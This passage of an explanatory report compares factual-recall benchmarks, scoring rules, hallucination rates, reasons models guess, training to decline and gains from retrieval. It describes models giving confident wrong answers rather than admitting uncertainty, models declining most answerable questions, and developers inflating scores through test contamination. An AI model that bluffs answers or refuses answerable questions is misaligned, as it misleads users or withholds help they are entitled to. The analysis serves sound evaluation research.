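Such filtering may put some models at a disadvantage. GPT-4o, one of the three filter models, scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from the same family as the filter model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each lost about 4 points, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception, since it lost nothing even though another Gemini model was used as a filter.

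Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) created *AA-Omniscience* for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. They used an automated agent to draw facts from authoritative sources and turn them into questions that only an expert should be able to answer. They tried each question on models from several companies to make sure it was hard enough, and the agent rewrote or removed unclear questions. Fewer than 2 percent of the questions concerned facts that first became public in 2025, so differences in knowledge cutoff had little effect on the first results.

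The original test had 6,000 questions. For version 1.1, released in October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and 600 it had published, then added new ones and corrected errors. It warns against comparing scores across the two versions. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

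Models aren't perfectly reliable on easy questions either. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4 percent in a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas illustrates the idea with a simple sum put to a chatbot a hundred times, so the result may be weak evidence of how well models recall facts.

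### One set of answers, five scores

Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of wrong ones, p the number of partly correct ones, d the number of declined questions and n the total number of questions. SimpleQA Verified has no grade for partly correct answers, so p is zero there. The last column extends the earlier example of a model that gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 40 wrong and declines 20.

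| Measure | Used in | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (A) | Both tests | c / n | 40% |
| Accuracy when attempted (P) | SimpleQA Verified | c / (c + i) | 50% |
| F1 score | SimpleQA Verified | 2AP / (A + P) | 44% |
| Net score | AA-Omniscience | 100 × (c − i) / n | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | AA-Omniscience | i / (p + i + d) | 67% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two kinds of accuracy, an average that falls closer to the lower one. It simplifies to c / (c + i + d/2), so a declined question counts half as much against a model as a wrong answer. The research group Epoch AI runs the same questions but reports plain accuracy, which treats declined questions and wrong answers alike.

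The net score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. A model that declined every question would score 0. In November 2025, that score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested, because only three had more right answers than wrong ones.

A hallucination rate of 67 percent means that when a model didn't give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one two-thirds of the time, and otherwise declined or was partly right. The rate isn't the share of all answers that were wrong, so a very accurate model can have a high one. If a model got 95 questions right, got 4 wrong and declined one, its rate would be 80 percent. A model that knows little can also have a low rate. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis at one point found the lowest rate, 1 percent, in MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters,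 judging by its name.

In both tests, another language model grades the answers. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the grades with the energy content of coke made from coal, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is wrong. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain of the value, the answer counts as declined.

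### The latest scores

On version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, followed by Carbon with 11 percent. The newer models Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are not among these leaders. They may have scored lower, or Artificial Analysis may not have added them yet.

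The formulas make it possible to fill in most of what these rankings leave out. If N is the net score, H the hallucination rate and A the accuracy, all written as fractions, then

N = A − H(1 − A), so A = (N + H) / (1 + H).

For Carbon, this gives (0.54 + 0.11) / 1.11, or about 59 percent correct. Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68 is 22 points above its net score of 46, so it answered 22 percent of the questions incorrectly, which makes its hallucination rate about 69 percent. Argon isn't among the top three on net score, so its net score is at most about 46. With a hallucination rate of 4 percent, it answered at most about 48 percent of the questions correctly.

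The table shows the results per 100 questions. The figures for Argon apply only if it reached that maximum, and the last column excludes partly correct answers.

| Model | Net score | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Wrong, as % of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 24 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 46 | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4 |

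Carbon's row adds up to 101 because of rounding. Small differences between models mean little, because even with 3,000 questions, the random selection of questions can shift an accuracy of 68 percent by about 1.7 points either way, and a net score of 46 by about 3. Carbon's lead over Fable 5.1 is larger than that, but Opus 5.5's lead over Fable 5.1 is not.

### Equal scores, different answers

Fable 5.1 and Argon could have the same net score and still be very different to use. Fable 5.1 gives about 20 more right answers per 100 questions than Argon, but also about 20 more wrong ones. These differences cancel out only because the test gives right and wrong answers equal weight. If a right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts k points, Fable 5.1 gets 68 − 22k points and Argon gets 48 − 2k. Fable 5.1 scores higher if k is below 1, and Argon does if k is above 1.

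Someone copying a growth rate into a report would probably set k well above 1, since a wrong figure may go unnoticed and they can look up any figure the model declines to give. Someone playing a pub quiz would set it to 0. Carbon does well for both kinds of user. It gives fewer right answers than Fable 5.1, but only about a fifth as many wrong ones.

These results don't show that Fable 5.1 has stored more facts than Argon, because Argon may have stored many of the facts it declined to give. Models in the WikiProfile test similarly failed to recall facts they could produce in context. Argon's accuracy is a lower limit on what it could get right if it had to answer every question.

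Greater willingness to answer can also cancel out a gain in knowledge. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2 percent of the questions correctly, up from 65.4 percent for Fable 5. But its hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6 to 72.6 percent. Wrong answers rose from 22.0 to 23.8 percent of all questions, the same 1.8-point increase as for correct answers, so the net score stayed at about 43. Fable 5.1 declined only 6.6 percent of the questions, even though the prompt told it to decline when unsure.

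Similarly, Claude Opus 5 scored seven points higher than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. The exact rate is uncertain, because Artificial Analysis lists an accuracy of 61 percent and a net score of 37 for Opus 5 at its highest effort setting, which imply a rate of about 62 percent.

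The Fable scores describe the product that Anthropic sells more than the memory of a single model, because Anthropic's servers pass requests flagged by its safety systems to an older Claude model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that this happened on 9 percent of the AA-Omniscience questions put to Fable 5.

Even so, models have improved a lot over the past year. In November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the best accuracy on the original test, at 39 percent. Gemini 3 Pro Preview later got 56 percent, according to Artificial Analysis, before Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 raised the record to 65 and 67 percent. GPT-5 answered about 49 percent of the questions wrong, roughly twice the share for Fable 5.1. Both models attempted nearly all the questions, so most of the improvement came from recalling more facts.

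### Asking with and without an instruction to guess

Jackson and colleagues told each model to answer only if it was confident and said that declining was better than answering incorrectly. Since August 27, 2026, Epoch AI has instead asked models for a single best guess on SimpleQA Verified, adding to each question a short text that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." It made the change because models had differed too much in how often they declined, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page. Epoch AI chose the wording with Generality Labs after testing nine instructions, and the question alone, on 12 models.

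The table shows how often three models declined to answer when given only the question, with no instruction to guess. The last column shows the accuracy each model would have had if every answer it gave had been right.

| Model | Declined, % | Highest possible accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 98 |

Haiku 4.5 originally declined so many questions that it could not have scored above 18 percent, however much it knew. When Epoch AI retested models with an instruction to guess, the average share of questions they declined fell from 15 percent to under 1 percent. Epoch AI then retired its older scores, which aren't comparable with the current ones. The current scores also aren't comparable with Google's official ranking, which uses the F1 score.

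Older results from Haas and colleagues show how much declining to answer can lower a model's accuracy. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3 percent of all questions correctly and Claude Opus 4 only 19.2 percent, but Opus 4 attempted just 35.5 percent of them. On the questions each model attempted, their accuracy was almost equal, at 55.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1 percent for Opus 4.

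If Opus 4 had guessed on the questions it declined and got a tenth of them right, its accuracy would have been about 26 percent. If its guesses had been as good as its other answers, it would have reached 54 percent and nearly tied with Gemini. The true figure is probably closer to 26 percent, because a model with any sense of what it knows will decline the questions it is likely to miss. Accuracy on attempted questions therefore overstates how much a cautious model knows, while accuracy on all questions understates it.

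Two models can change order depending on whether accuracy is measured on all questions or only on those they attempted. GPT-5 mini answered 17.3 percent of all questions correctly, compared with 23.0 percent for o4-mini. On the questions each model attempted, GPT-5 mini was right 42.8 percent of the time, compared with 23.8 percent for o4-mini. GPT-5 mini also had a slightly higher F1 score, which combines the two measures.

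When models are told to guess, they all attempt almost the same questions, so accuracy is a fairer measure of what they can recall. It still includes some lucky guesses. A model that can recall the answers to 30 of 100 questions and guesses a tenth of the rest correctly will score 37. More importantly for users, the test no longer measures how models respond when someone simply asks. A person who put these questions to Haiku 4.5 without that instruction would mostly get "I don't know" as the answer, which the new accuracy score doesn't show.

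Models do not always decline less often when given only the question than when invited to decline. In the first AA-Omniscience results, where the prompt invited models to decline, none of the 36 models, including Haiku 4.5, declined more than 58 percent of the questions. Haiku 4.5 declined 82 percent on SimpleQA Verified, which gave it only the question. The kind of question must matter too, or perhaps the settings. Haiku may be more likely to answer a question about law or software than one about an obscure footballer.

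A company's older models are also a poor guide to how often its newer ones decline to answer. The Claude models in Epoch AI's example declined most questions, and three other Claude models declined every question about Kotawala's invented financial series, but Fable 5.1 attempts more than nine in ten questions on AA-Omniscience. Google's models seem to have changed in the opposite direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined almost nothing on SimpleQA Verified, whereas Argon leaves at least half of the AA-Omniscience questions without a full answer. The tests and prompts differ, so the size of these changes is uncertain.

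### Questions that models may have seen

A test is contaminated if its questions and answers were in a model's training text. A model may fairly learn from a news story that a drummer opened a restaurant in a certain town. But if its training text also included the test question and answer, its score is no longer a good measure of how well it recalls other similar facts. A few copies of the test online could greatly increase the number of times an obscure fact appears in the training text.

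SimpleQA Verified is vulnerable to contamination because all its questions and answers are public. Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct is contaminated. A developer can also raise a model's score without copying any questions, by adding web pages that contain the answers to the training text. Yandex's search for such pages shows how easy this would be. The model would then know more facts, but its score would overstate its knowledge of subjects outside the test.

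Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private. When it launched version 1.1, it compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. This shows that the two sets are about equally hard, but it can't rule out later contamination, since the public questions had only just come out. Repeating the comparison in a year will be more useful, because a much higher score on the public set could then mean that a model had trained on those questions.

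### What the tests reveal about numbers

SimpleQA Verified contains many more numerical questions than WikiProfile. The answer is a number for 19 percent of SimpleQA Verified's questions and a date for another 22 percent. Neither Haas and colleagues nor Epoch AI reports accuracy by type of answer, and Artificial Analysis breaks its results down by field. Models could therefore recall numbers much less accurately than names without the average score showing it.

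Few of the numerical questions resemble official statistics. They ask, for example, how many games a basketball player appeared in during one season, or how much older a painter was than his first wife. Haas and colleagues sorted 201 of them by how exact an answer had to be:

- 89 required an exact match, mostly because they asked for a count of 50 or less.
- 84 allowed an error of about 1 percent, mostly for quantities from 51 to 10,000.
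- 12 allowed about 5 percent, mostly for larger quantities such as populations and national budgets.
- 16 had answers that were not meaningful quantities, such as identifiers or plain errors.

The dozen large quantities are closest to what a statistical office publishes, but the rule is too loose to distinguish one year or edition from another. If a country's budget grows by 3 percent a year, last year's figure would be marked correct for this year. Even the 1 percent rule accepts 8,333 as the number of United Nations volunteers in 2019, when the recorded number is 8,282. The original rule was too strict because it required a match to the last significant figure. The grader rejected an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle because the reference answer was 2,111,578.

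When Haas and colleagues introduced the margins for numerical answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score rose from 56.5 to 58.4 percent. On the 1,073 questions left at that stage, this corresponds to about 20 answers. If all of them were numerical, as they should be, the new rule changed about one in ten of Gemini's numerical answers from wrong to right.

A wrong answer key can also lower a model's score. Haas and colleagues print an example question that asks for the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, and give the answer as 33.7738. That is the city's longitude; its latitude is about 14 degrees south. A model that answers correctly is therefore marked wrong.

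Epoch AI shows each model's answers to all the questions, so readers could calculate accuracy for numbers alone. With about 190 such questions, the result would have a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way. That would be precise enough to detect a large gap between numbers and names, but not to rank models with similar scores.

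## Why do models guess when they could decline?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered July 3, then June 15, then January 1, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

A group of researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, attributed guessing to both training and testing. Pretraining leaves a model with wrong answers to some questions, even if its training text has no errors. Later training could teach the model to decline those questions, but most tests that developers use to compare models reward a guess over "I don't know". The group published a revised version of their paper in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

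### Why pretraining produces wrong answers

A base model, which has only been pretrained, imitates the text it has seen. It rarely misspells a word because spelling follows patterns, but learning a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it predict another person's. Kalai and colleagues call facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, arbitrary.

Their proof starts from a different task, which is telling true statements from false ones. Mix true birthday statements with an equal number of random false ones, and count the model as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of wrong answers to a question. Then

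w ≥ 2m − V/E − δ.

Here w is the share of the model's own statements that are wrong, m is the share of the mixed statements that it misjudges, and V is the number of valid answers. A birthday question has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If the model misjudges 10 percent of the mixed statements, at least 19.5 percent minus δ of its own statements will be wrong.

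The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often such statements occur in real text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if it were large, scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down would improve the model's predictions.

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate to the singleton rate, s. This is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

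w ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Suppose the training text contains a billion birthday statements, and 20 percent of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. The two middle terms are each about half a percentage point, so a base model with a small δ will get at least 19 percent of birthdays wrong. With only 10,000 statements, the third term alone is 90 points, so the formula gives no useful lower bound on the error rate.

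The idea behind s comes from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of observations seen only once. If a fifth of birthday statements are about people mentioned only once, about a fifth of further statements would be about people the model has not seen. Asked about one of these people, a calibrated base model gives a date about as often as real text does, but has no way to pick the right one. The model may well have memorized the birthdays that appeared once, but their share is used to estimate how many others are missing.

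The singleton rate, s, is a share of statements, not of people. If 200 people appear once each and 80 people appear ten times each, 71 percent of the people are singletons, but s is only 20 percent because they account for 200 of the 1,000 statements.

Official statistics fit this analysis only partly. An unemployment rate between 3.0 and 10.0 percent has 71 possible values, so the term 2/E grows to about 3 points. Neighbouring months also have similar rates, so a model can guess close to a figure it has never seen. However, the formula gives only a minimum error rate, and real models also miss facts they have seen several times. In Kotawala's experiment with invented returns, one mention of a value in the training text made almost no difference. Kalai and colleagues note that models still often invent scholarly references, even though many web pages repeat the real ones, and suggest that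 a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles.

The theory also explains little about outdated figures. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the original 2024 version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is anything that belongs to the distribution of documents, whether or not it is true. By that standard, a first estimate of GDP growth is still a fact after the statistical office has revised it.

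### Whether the bound applies to a model that can decline

The 2024 version left open whether a model could escape the bound by declining, because it didn't include "I don't know" as a possible answer. The 2025 version counts declining as a valid answer, and the bound still holds, even if the training text contains many examples of people admitting that they don't know.

But this result holds only for a model that stays close to its training text. A model that always declines makes no errors but has a large δ. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. Pretraining therefore explains where the wrong answers come from, but not why they remain after later training.

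### What a guess is worth

Suppose a model is 30 percent sure of an answer. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns 0. If the test subtracts a point for a wrong answer, a guess earns −0.4 points on average (0.3 − 0.7), so declining is better.

For any scoring rule, let C, W and D be the points for a correct answer, a wrong answer and declining. A guess pays if the chance of being right is above

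p* = (D − W) / (C − W).

If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the probability of being correct is above L/(1 + L). *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) credits this threshold to C. K. Chow, who wrote about errors in machine recognition in 1970.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Average value of a guess at 30 percent | A guess pays above |
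|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 90% |

The F1 score, which Google uses for SimpleQA Verified, only weakly discourages guessing. Answering one more question raises the score on average if the chance of being right is more than half the current F1 score. A model with an F1 score of 56 percent therefore gains by guessing whenever it is more than 28 percent sure of its answer.

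Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of them mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, and "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains invented information.

Such grading can rank o4-mini above the more cautious GPT-5 mini. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, o4-mini got 75 percent of the original SimpleQA questions wrong and GPT-5 mini 26 percent, yet o4-mini was slightly more accurate, at 24 percent against 22. If each wrong answer lost a point, o4-mini would score −51 and GPT-5 mini −4. GPT-5 mini also seems able to recall more facts, since Kalai and colleagues found that it became the more accurate of the two once the prompt stated how they would score the answers.

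The claim that scoring rules lead models to guess is the least tested part of the argument. Kalai and colleagues didn't train one model under each scoring rule and compare the results. They argue that developers choose data, methods and finished models by their scores, which is plausible, but a developer can also reward declining in training without waiting for the public tests to change. OpenAI's own guidelines rank a wrong answer below no answer, and o4-mini still answered nearly every question.

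Artificial Analysis found that accuracy rises with model size but the hallucination rate doesn't fall, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. This is indirect evidence that models guess because of choices made in their training.

### Telling models the stakes

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests keep their questions but state the scoring rule in the prompt. To see what this would change, they gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models. They also tried to reduce errors by having the model answer twice, compare its answers and decline if they disagreed. The table gives approximate percentages, calculated from the published scores, for prompts that did not mention scoring.

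| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | Declined, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The check removed a third of Opus 4.5's wrong answers and about two-thirds of the other models'. It also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

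The models did respond to the stated rule. Opus 4.5 raised its accuracy from 37 to 46 percent when told that only correct answers earned credit. If the gain came from questions it would otherwise have declined, it got about 27 percent of those right, so it had been declining at roughly the confidence in the example above. GPT-5 improved from 5 to 18 and Grok 4 from 2 to 22, on a scale where 100 is perfect, when told that declining would earn half credit, which is equivalent to a one-point penalty for a wrong answer.

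The models did not become cautious enough under the scoring rule. When the rule made it worthwhile to answer only above 75 percent confidence, all four models had negative scores, so they were right on fewer than 75 percent of the questions they chose to answer. A model that could judge its own chances would have been right more often, because it would have answered only when its chance of being right was above 75 percent. Scores were also negative at the 90 percent threshold, though mistakes in the answer key may account for some of that loss, because marking a correct answer wrong lowers the score by ten points. The 75 percent result is hard to explain this way, and it suggests that better scoring won't be enough if a model misjudges how likely it is to be right.

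Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests that don't state their scoring rule have one advantage, because users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. A model could learn to be careful when a prompt mentions penalties but still guess when someone just asks for the inflation rate.

### How well models judge their own answers

Confidence can mean the probabilities inside a model or what the model states in words, and the two may not agree. In multiple-choice tests that OpenAI published in 2023, the base version of GPT-4 assigned probabilities to the answers that closely matched how often those answers were right. The match was much worse after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards some answers over others.

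A model can have good internal probabilities and still guess. A base model that gives a date a probability of 30 percent will write that date 30 percent of the time and other dates the rest of the time. Later training has to teach the model to turn that probability into a useful answer, either by declining or by saying how unsure it is. That training breaks calibration as measured by δ, because the model then declines more often than its training text does, but its stated confidence could still be accurate.

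Results for numbers are discouraging so far. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o's stated confidence in economic figures was only weakly related to its errors, although GPT-4o is now an old model. Comparing two answers may not help much either. In Kotawala's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated most of its wrong stock returns almost unchanged, so a check like the one above would have missed them.

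Confidence in a number also depends on how close the answer has to be. Suppose a model assigns a 30 percent probability to a growth rate of 4.9 percent, and 25 percent each to 4.8 and 5.0 percent. It should decline if only the exact figure counts and wrong answers lose a point. But it can be 80 percent sure that growth was within 0.1 percentage points of 4.9, which is often precise enough for a reader. Kalai and colleagues concede that grading answers only as correct, wrong or declined doesn't account for this kind of hedge.

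### When a name seems familiar

Incentives may explain why a model guesses, but not what happens inside it when it does. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced part of that process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, patterns of activity that represent a concept, and tested them by switching them on or off.

Researchers studying Claude found that it declines by default. When a user asks a question, "can't answer" features inside the model become active. If the model recognizes a name in the question, "known answer" features suppress them and the model answers. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude said basketball, but it declined to answer about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude claimed that he played chess.

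The same thing can happen without any interference when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default of declining, even though the model has not stored the fact in question. The model then produces the most plausible continuation, which is an invented answer. For example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write.

This explanation fits Kotawala's finding that Claude models declined questions about invented return series but Opus 4.7 answered nearly all questions about real, obscure ones. It also suggests why statistics are risky. In a question about UK growth in the first quarter of 1973, the country, the measure and the year are all familiar, but the figure may be missing from the model's memory. The study behind this explanation covered a small model that Anthropic has since replaced, and mostly questions about people,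 so it is uncertain whether today's models treat economic series the same way.

### Training a model to decline

Many current reinforcement learning methods have the model attempt a question several times, then make the attempts that scored above average more likely. Suppose that out of ten attempts, three are right, six are wrong and one is "I don't know". If only correct answers earn a point, the average is 0.3. Declining earns 0, which is below average, so training makes it less common. If wrong answers also lose a point, the average is −0.3. Declining is now above average and becomes more common, while correct answers still gain the most.

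*The Missing "I Don't Know"* lists four methods that use three levels of reward in this way: TruthRL, AbstainR1, KeRLQA and Reinforced Hesitation. It argues that such advances stay isolated as long as tests mark answers only as right or wrong.

The reward can also make a model decline too often. Once the model declines on all ten attempts at a question, every attempt scores the same, so it has no signal to learn from, even if it could have recalled the answer. Teaching it more facts at this stage could eventually increase hallucination. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

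The harm from a model declining too often depends on whether the user can get the answer another way. Someone with no other source loses every correct answer the model would have given. If the system can search, a refusal adds only a little time and expense. Jackson and colleagues therefore suggest that models which recall few facts but seldom guess, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, may suit systems with tools. A model that misjudges which facts it can recall may search unnecessarily, or fail to search when it should.

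### The latest drop in wrong answers

In September 2026, OpenAI and Google released models that guess much less than their predecessors. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 51 percent, down from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports a rate of 15 percent for that model. These figures come from the older version of the test and imply roughly the following results per 100 questions.

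| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 38 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 8 | 42 |

Most of the improvement from Sol to Astra came from questions that Astra declined or only partly answered. But Astra also gained some correct answers, whereas a model that had only become more cautious would have lost some. Astra must have recalled more facts, become better at spotting its own errors, or both.

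Argon's low accuracy looks more like a result of added caution. It was 5 points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older and generally much weaker model, and 13 points below Astra's. If caution is the reason, Epoch AI's instruction to guess should raise Argon's accuracy well above 50 percent on the same questions.

The companies have disclosed little that would explain these results. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI's own hallucination rate for Astra fell from 12.2 to 4.2 percent. That must be a different measure, since Artificial Analysis' rates are many times higher. Before the Gemini 4 models came out, Mashable reported that Google did not publish hallucination rates for its latest models, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) mentions hallucinations only as a general limitation of such models. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) probably confused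 two models, since Artificial Analysis' own ranking for version 1.1 lists the 4 percent rate for Argon, not Carbon.

None of these figures shows whether the companies rewarded declining in training, taught the models to judge their own answers better, or did something else. One possible reason for the change is that incentives shifted. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' overall index combined ten tests, and AA-Omniscience was not among them. By October 2026 it was one of nine, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). A model that guesses wrongly now loses points in a ranking that developers care about, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues had asked for. But the timing alone can't show that the new index changed the models' behavior.

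Newer models may also be better at following the test's instruction to decline when unsure. If so, they could still guess more often when a user asks a question without that instruction.

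## How much does retrieval improve accuracy?

In 2026 tests, search raised the accuracy of leading models by about 20 to 30 percentage points on facts that change over time. On obscure recent events, it raised accuracy from almost zero to around 40 percent. Search can add very little when a model can already answer correctly from memory.

### The same questions, with and without search

The fairest way to measure the gain is to ask the same model the same questions twice, once from memory and once with retrieval. Hu, Singh and colleagues did this in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), testing 13 models on questions whose answers change over time, drawn from three existing sets. The hardest set is SealQA, whose writers reworked each question until leading models consistently failed. Judging from the published percentages, there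 were only 144 questions in total, so a difference of a few points between models means little.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares long answers written with and without browsing. The prompts include LongFact-Objects, which asks for details about specific people, places and things, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. OpenAI's o3 model split each answer into claims and checked them on the web. The charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* show the share of claims that were wrong.

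*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests search agents, which search and read repeatedly before they answer. It uses BrowseComp, an older set of 1,266 questions meant to require long browsing, and 335 new questions, written for the paper, that depend on facts less than 90 days old.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except in the LongFact and FActScore rows, which give the percentage of claims not found to be wrong. The BrowseComp rows count a question as correct if any of four attempts was right. The last column divides the gain from retrieval by the percentage the model missed without it. For example, GPT-5.4 missed 51.4 percent of the changing facts without search, and search raised its accuracy by 21.5 points, which is 42 percent of what it had missed.

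| Model | Question set | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Gain, points | Gain as % of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Changing facts | 48.6 | 70.1 | 21.5 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Changing facts | 34.0 | 64.6 | 30.6 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Changing facts | 26.4 | 49.3 | 22.9 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Changing facts | 25.0 | 51.4 | 26.4 | 35 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Changing facts | 16.7 | 40.3 | 23.6 | 28 |
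| Gemma 4 31B | Changing facts | 15.3 | 17.4 | 2.1 | 2 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | LongFact-Objects | 98.6 | 99.2 | 0.6 | 43 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | FActScore | 96.3 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 73 |
| o3 | LongFact-Objects | 92.1 | 94.9 | 2.8 | 35 |
| o3 | FActScore | 75.8 | 94.3 | 18.5 | 76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | BrowseComp | 20.4 | 69.8 | 49.4 | 62 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | BrowseComp | 44.5 | 73.0 | 28.5 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | LiveBrowseComp | under 2 | 43.2 | over 41 | 42 to 43 |

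GPT-5.4 gained about twice as many points from search on LiveBrowseComp as on the test of changing facts, but in both tests search corrected almost the same share of the answers it had missed from memory. The questions differ in difficulty, so the similar shares may be a coincidence. Still, the comparison shows that the gain in points depends heavily on how much the model could already answer from memory.

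The gain also depends on how well a model uses what it finds, since Gemma 4 31B hardly improved. For some models, the search tool matters too. GPT-5.4 did much worse with third-party search tools than with its built-in search, but an open model did about equally well with both tools Hu and colleagues tried.

The LongFact and FActScore results are harder to compare with the others. A long answer contains many easy claims, and browsing may change which claims a model makes as well as how many are right. The system card also gives scores on SimpleQA, but only without web access.

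### When retrieval makes answers worse

Even when retrieval raises overall accuracy, a model may get some questions wrong that it answers correctly from memory. In *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), Mallen, Asai and colleagues counted these cases using PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions on subjects from famous to obscure. They generated the questions from the public database Wikidata, using templates such as "Who was the director of", and measured fame by monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. GPT-3 answered each question once from memory and once with a Wikipedia paragraph picked by the search program Contriever.

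| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 24% | 10% |
| Wrong from memory | 17% | 49% |

Retrieval raised GPT-3's accuracy from 34 to 41 percent. It corrected 17 percent of the answers and turned another 10 percent from right to wrong. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer in 88 percent of the cases that retrieval corrected, but in only 14 percent of those where it introduced an error.

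Retrieval helped mainly on questions about obscure subjects. On the 4,000 questions with the least-viewed subjects, GPT-3 answered 19 percent correctly from memory, and a model with 2.7 billion parameters did better using the retrieval system Contriever. On questions about famous subjects, GPT-3 was at least as accurate from memory as with retrieval.

A short calculation shows why. Let A be a model's accuracy from memory, f the share of its misses that retrieval fixes, and b the share of its right answers that retrieval breaks. Then

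change in accuracy = f(1 − A) − bA.

In the PopQA test, retrieval corrected 26 percent of the answers the model got wrong from memory (f = 17/66) and spoiled 29 percent of those it got right (b = 10/34). At those rates, retrieval leaves accuracy unchanged on a group of questions if the model answers f / (f + b), or 47 percent, of them correctly from memory. It lowers accuracy if the model does better than that from memory, as GPT-3 could on famous subjects. Both rates probably vary with the subject's fame, so the threshold is only a rough guide.

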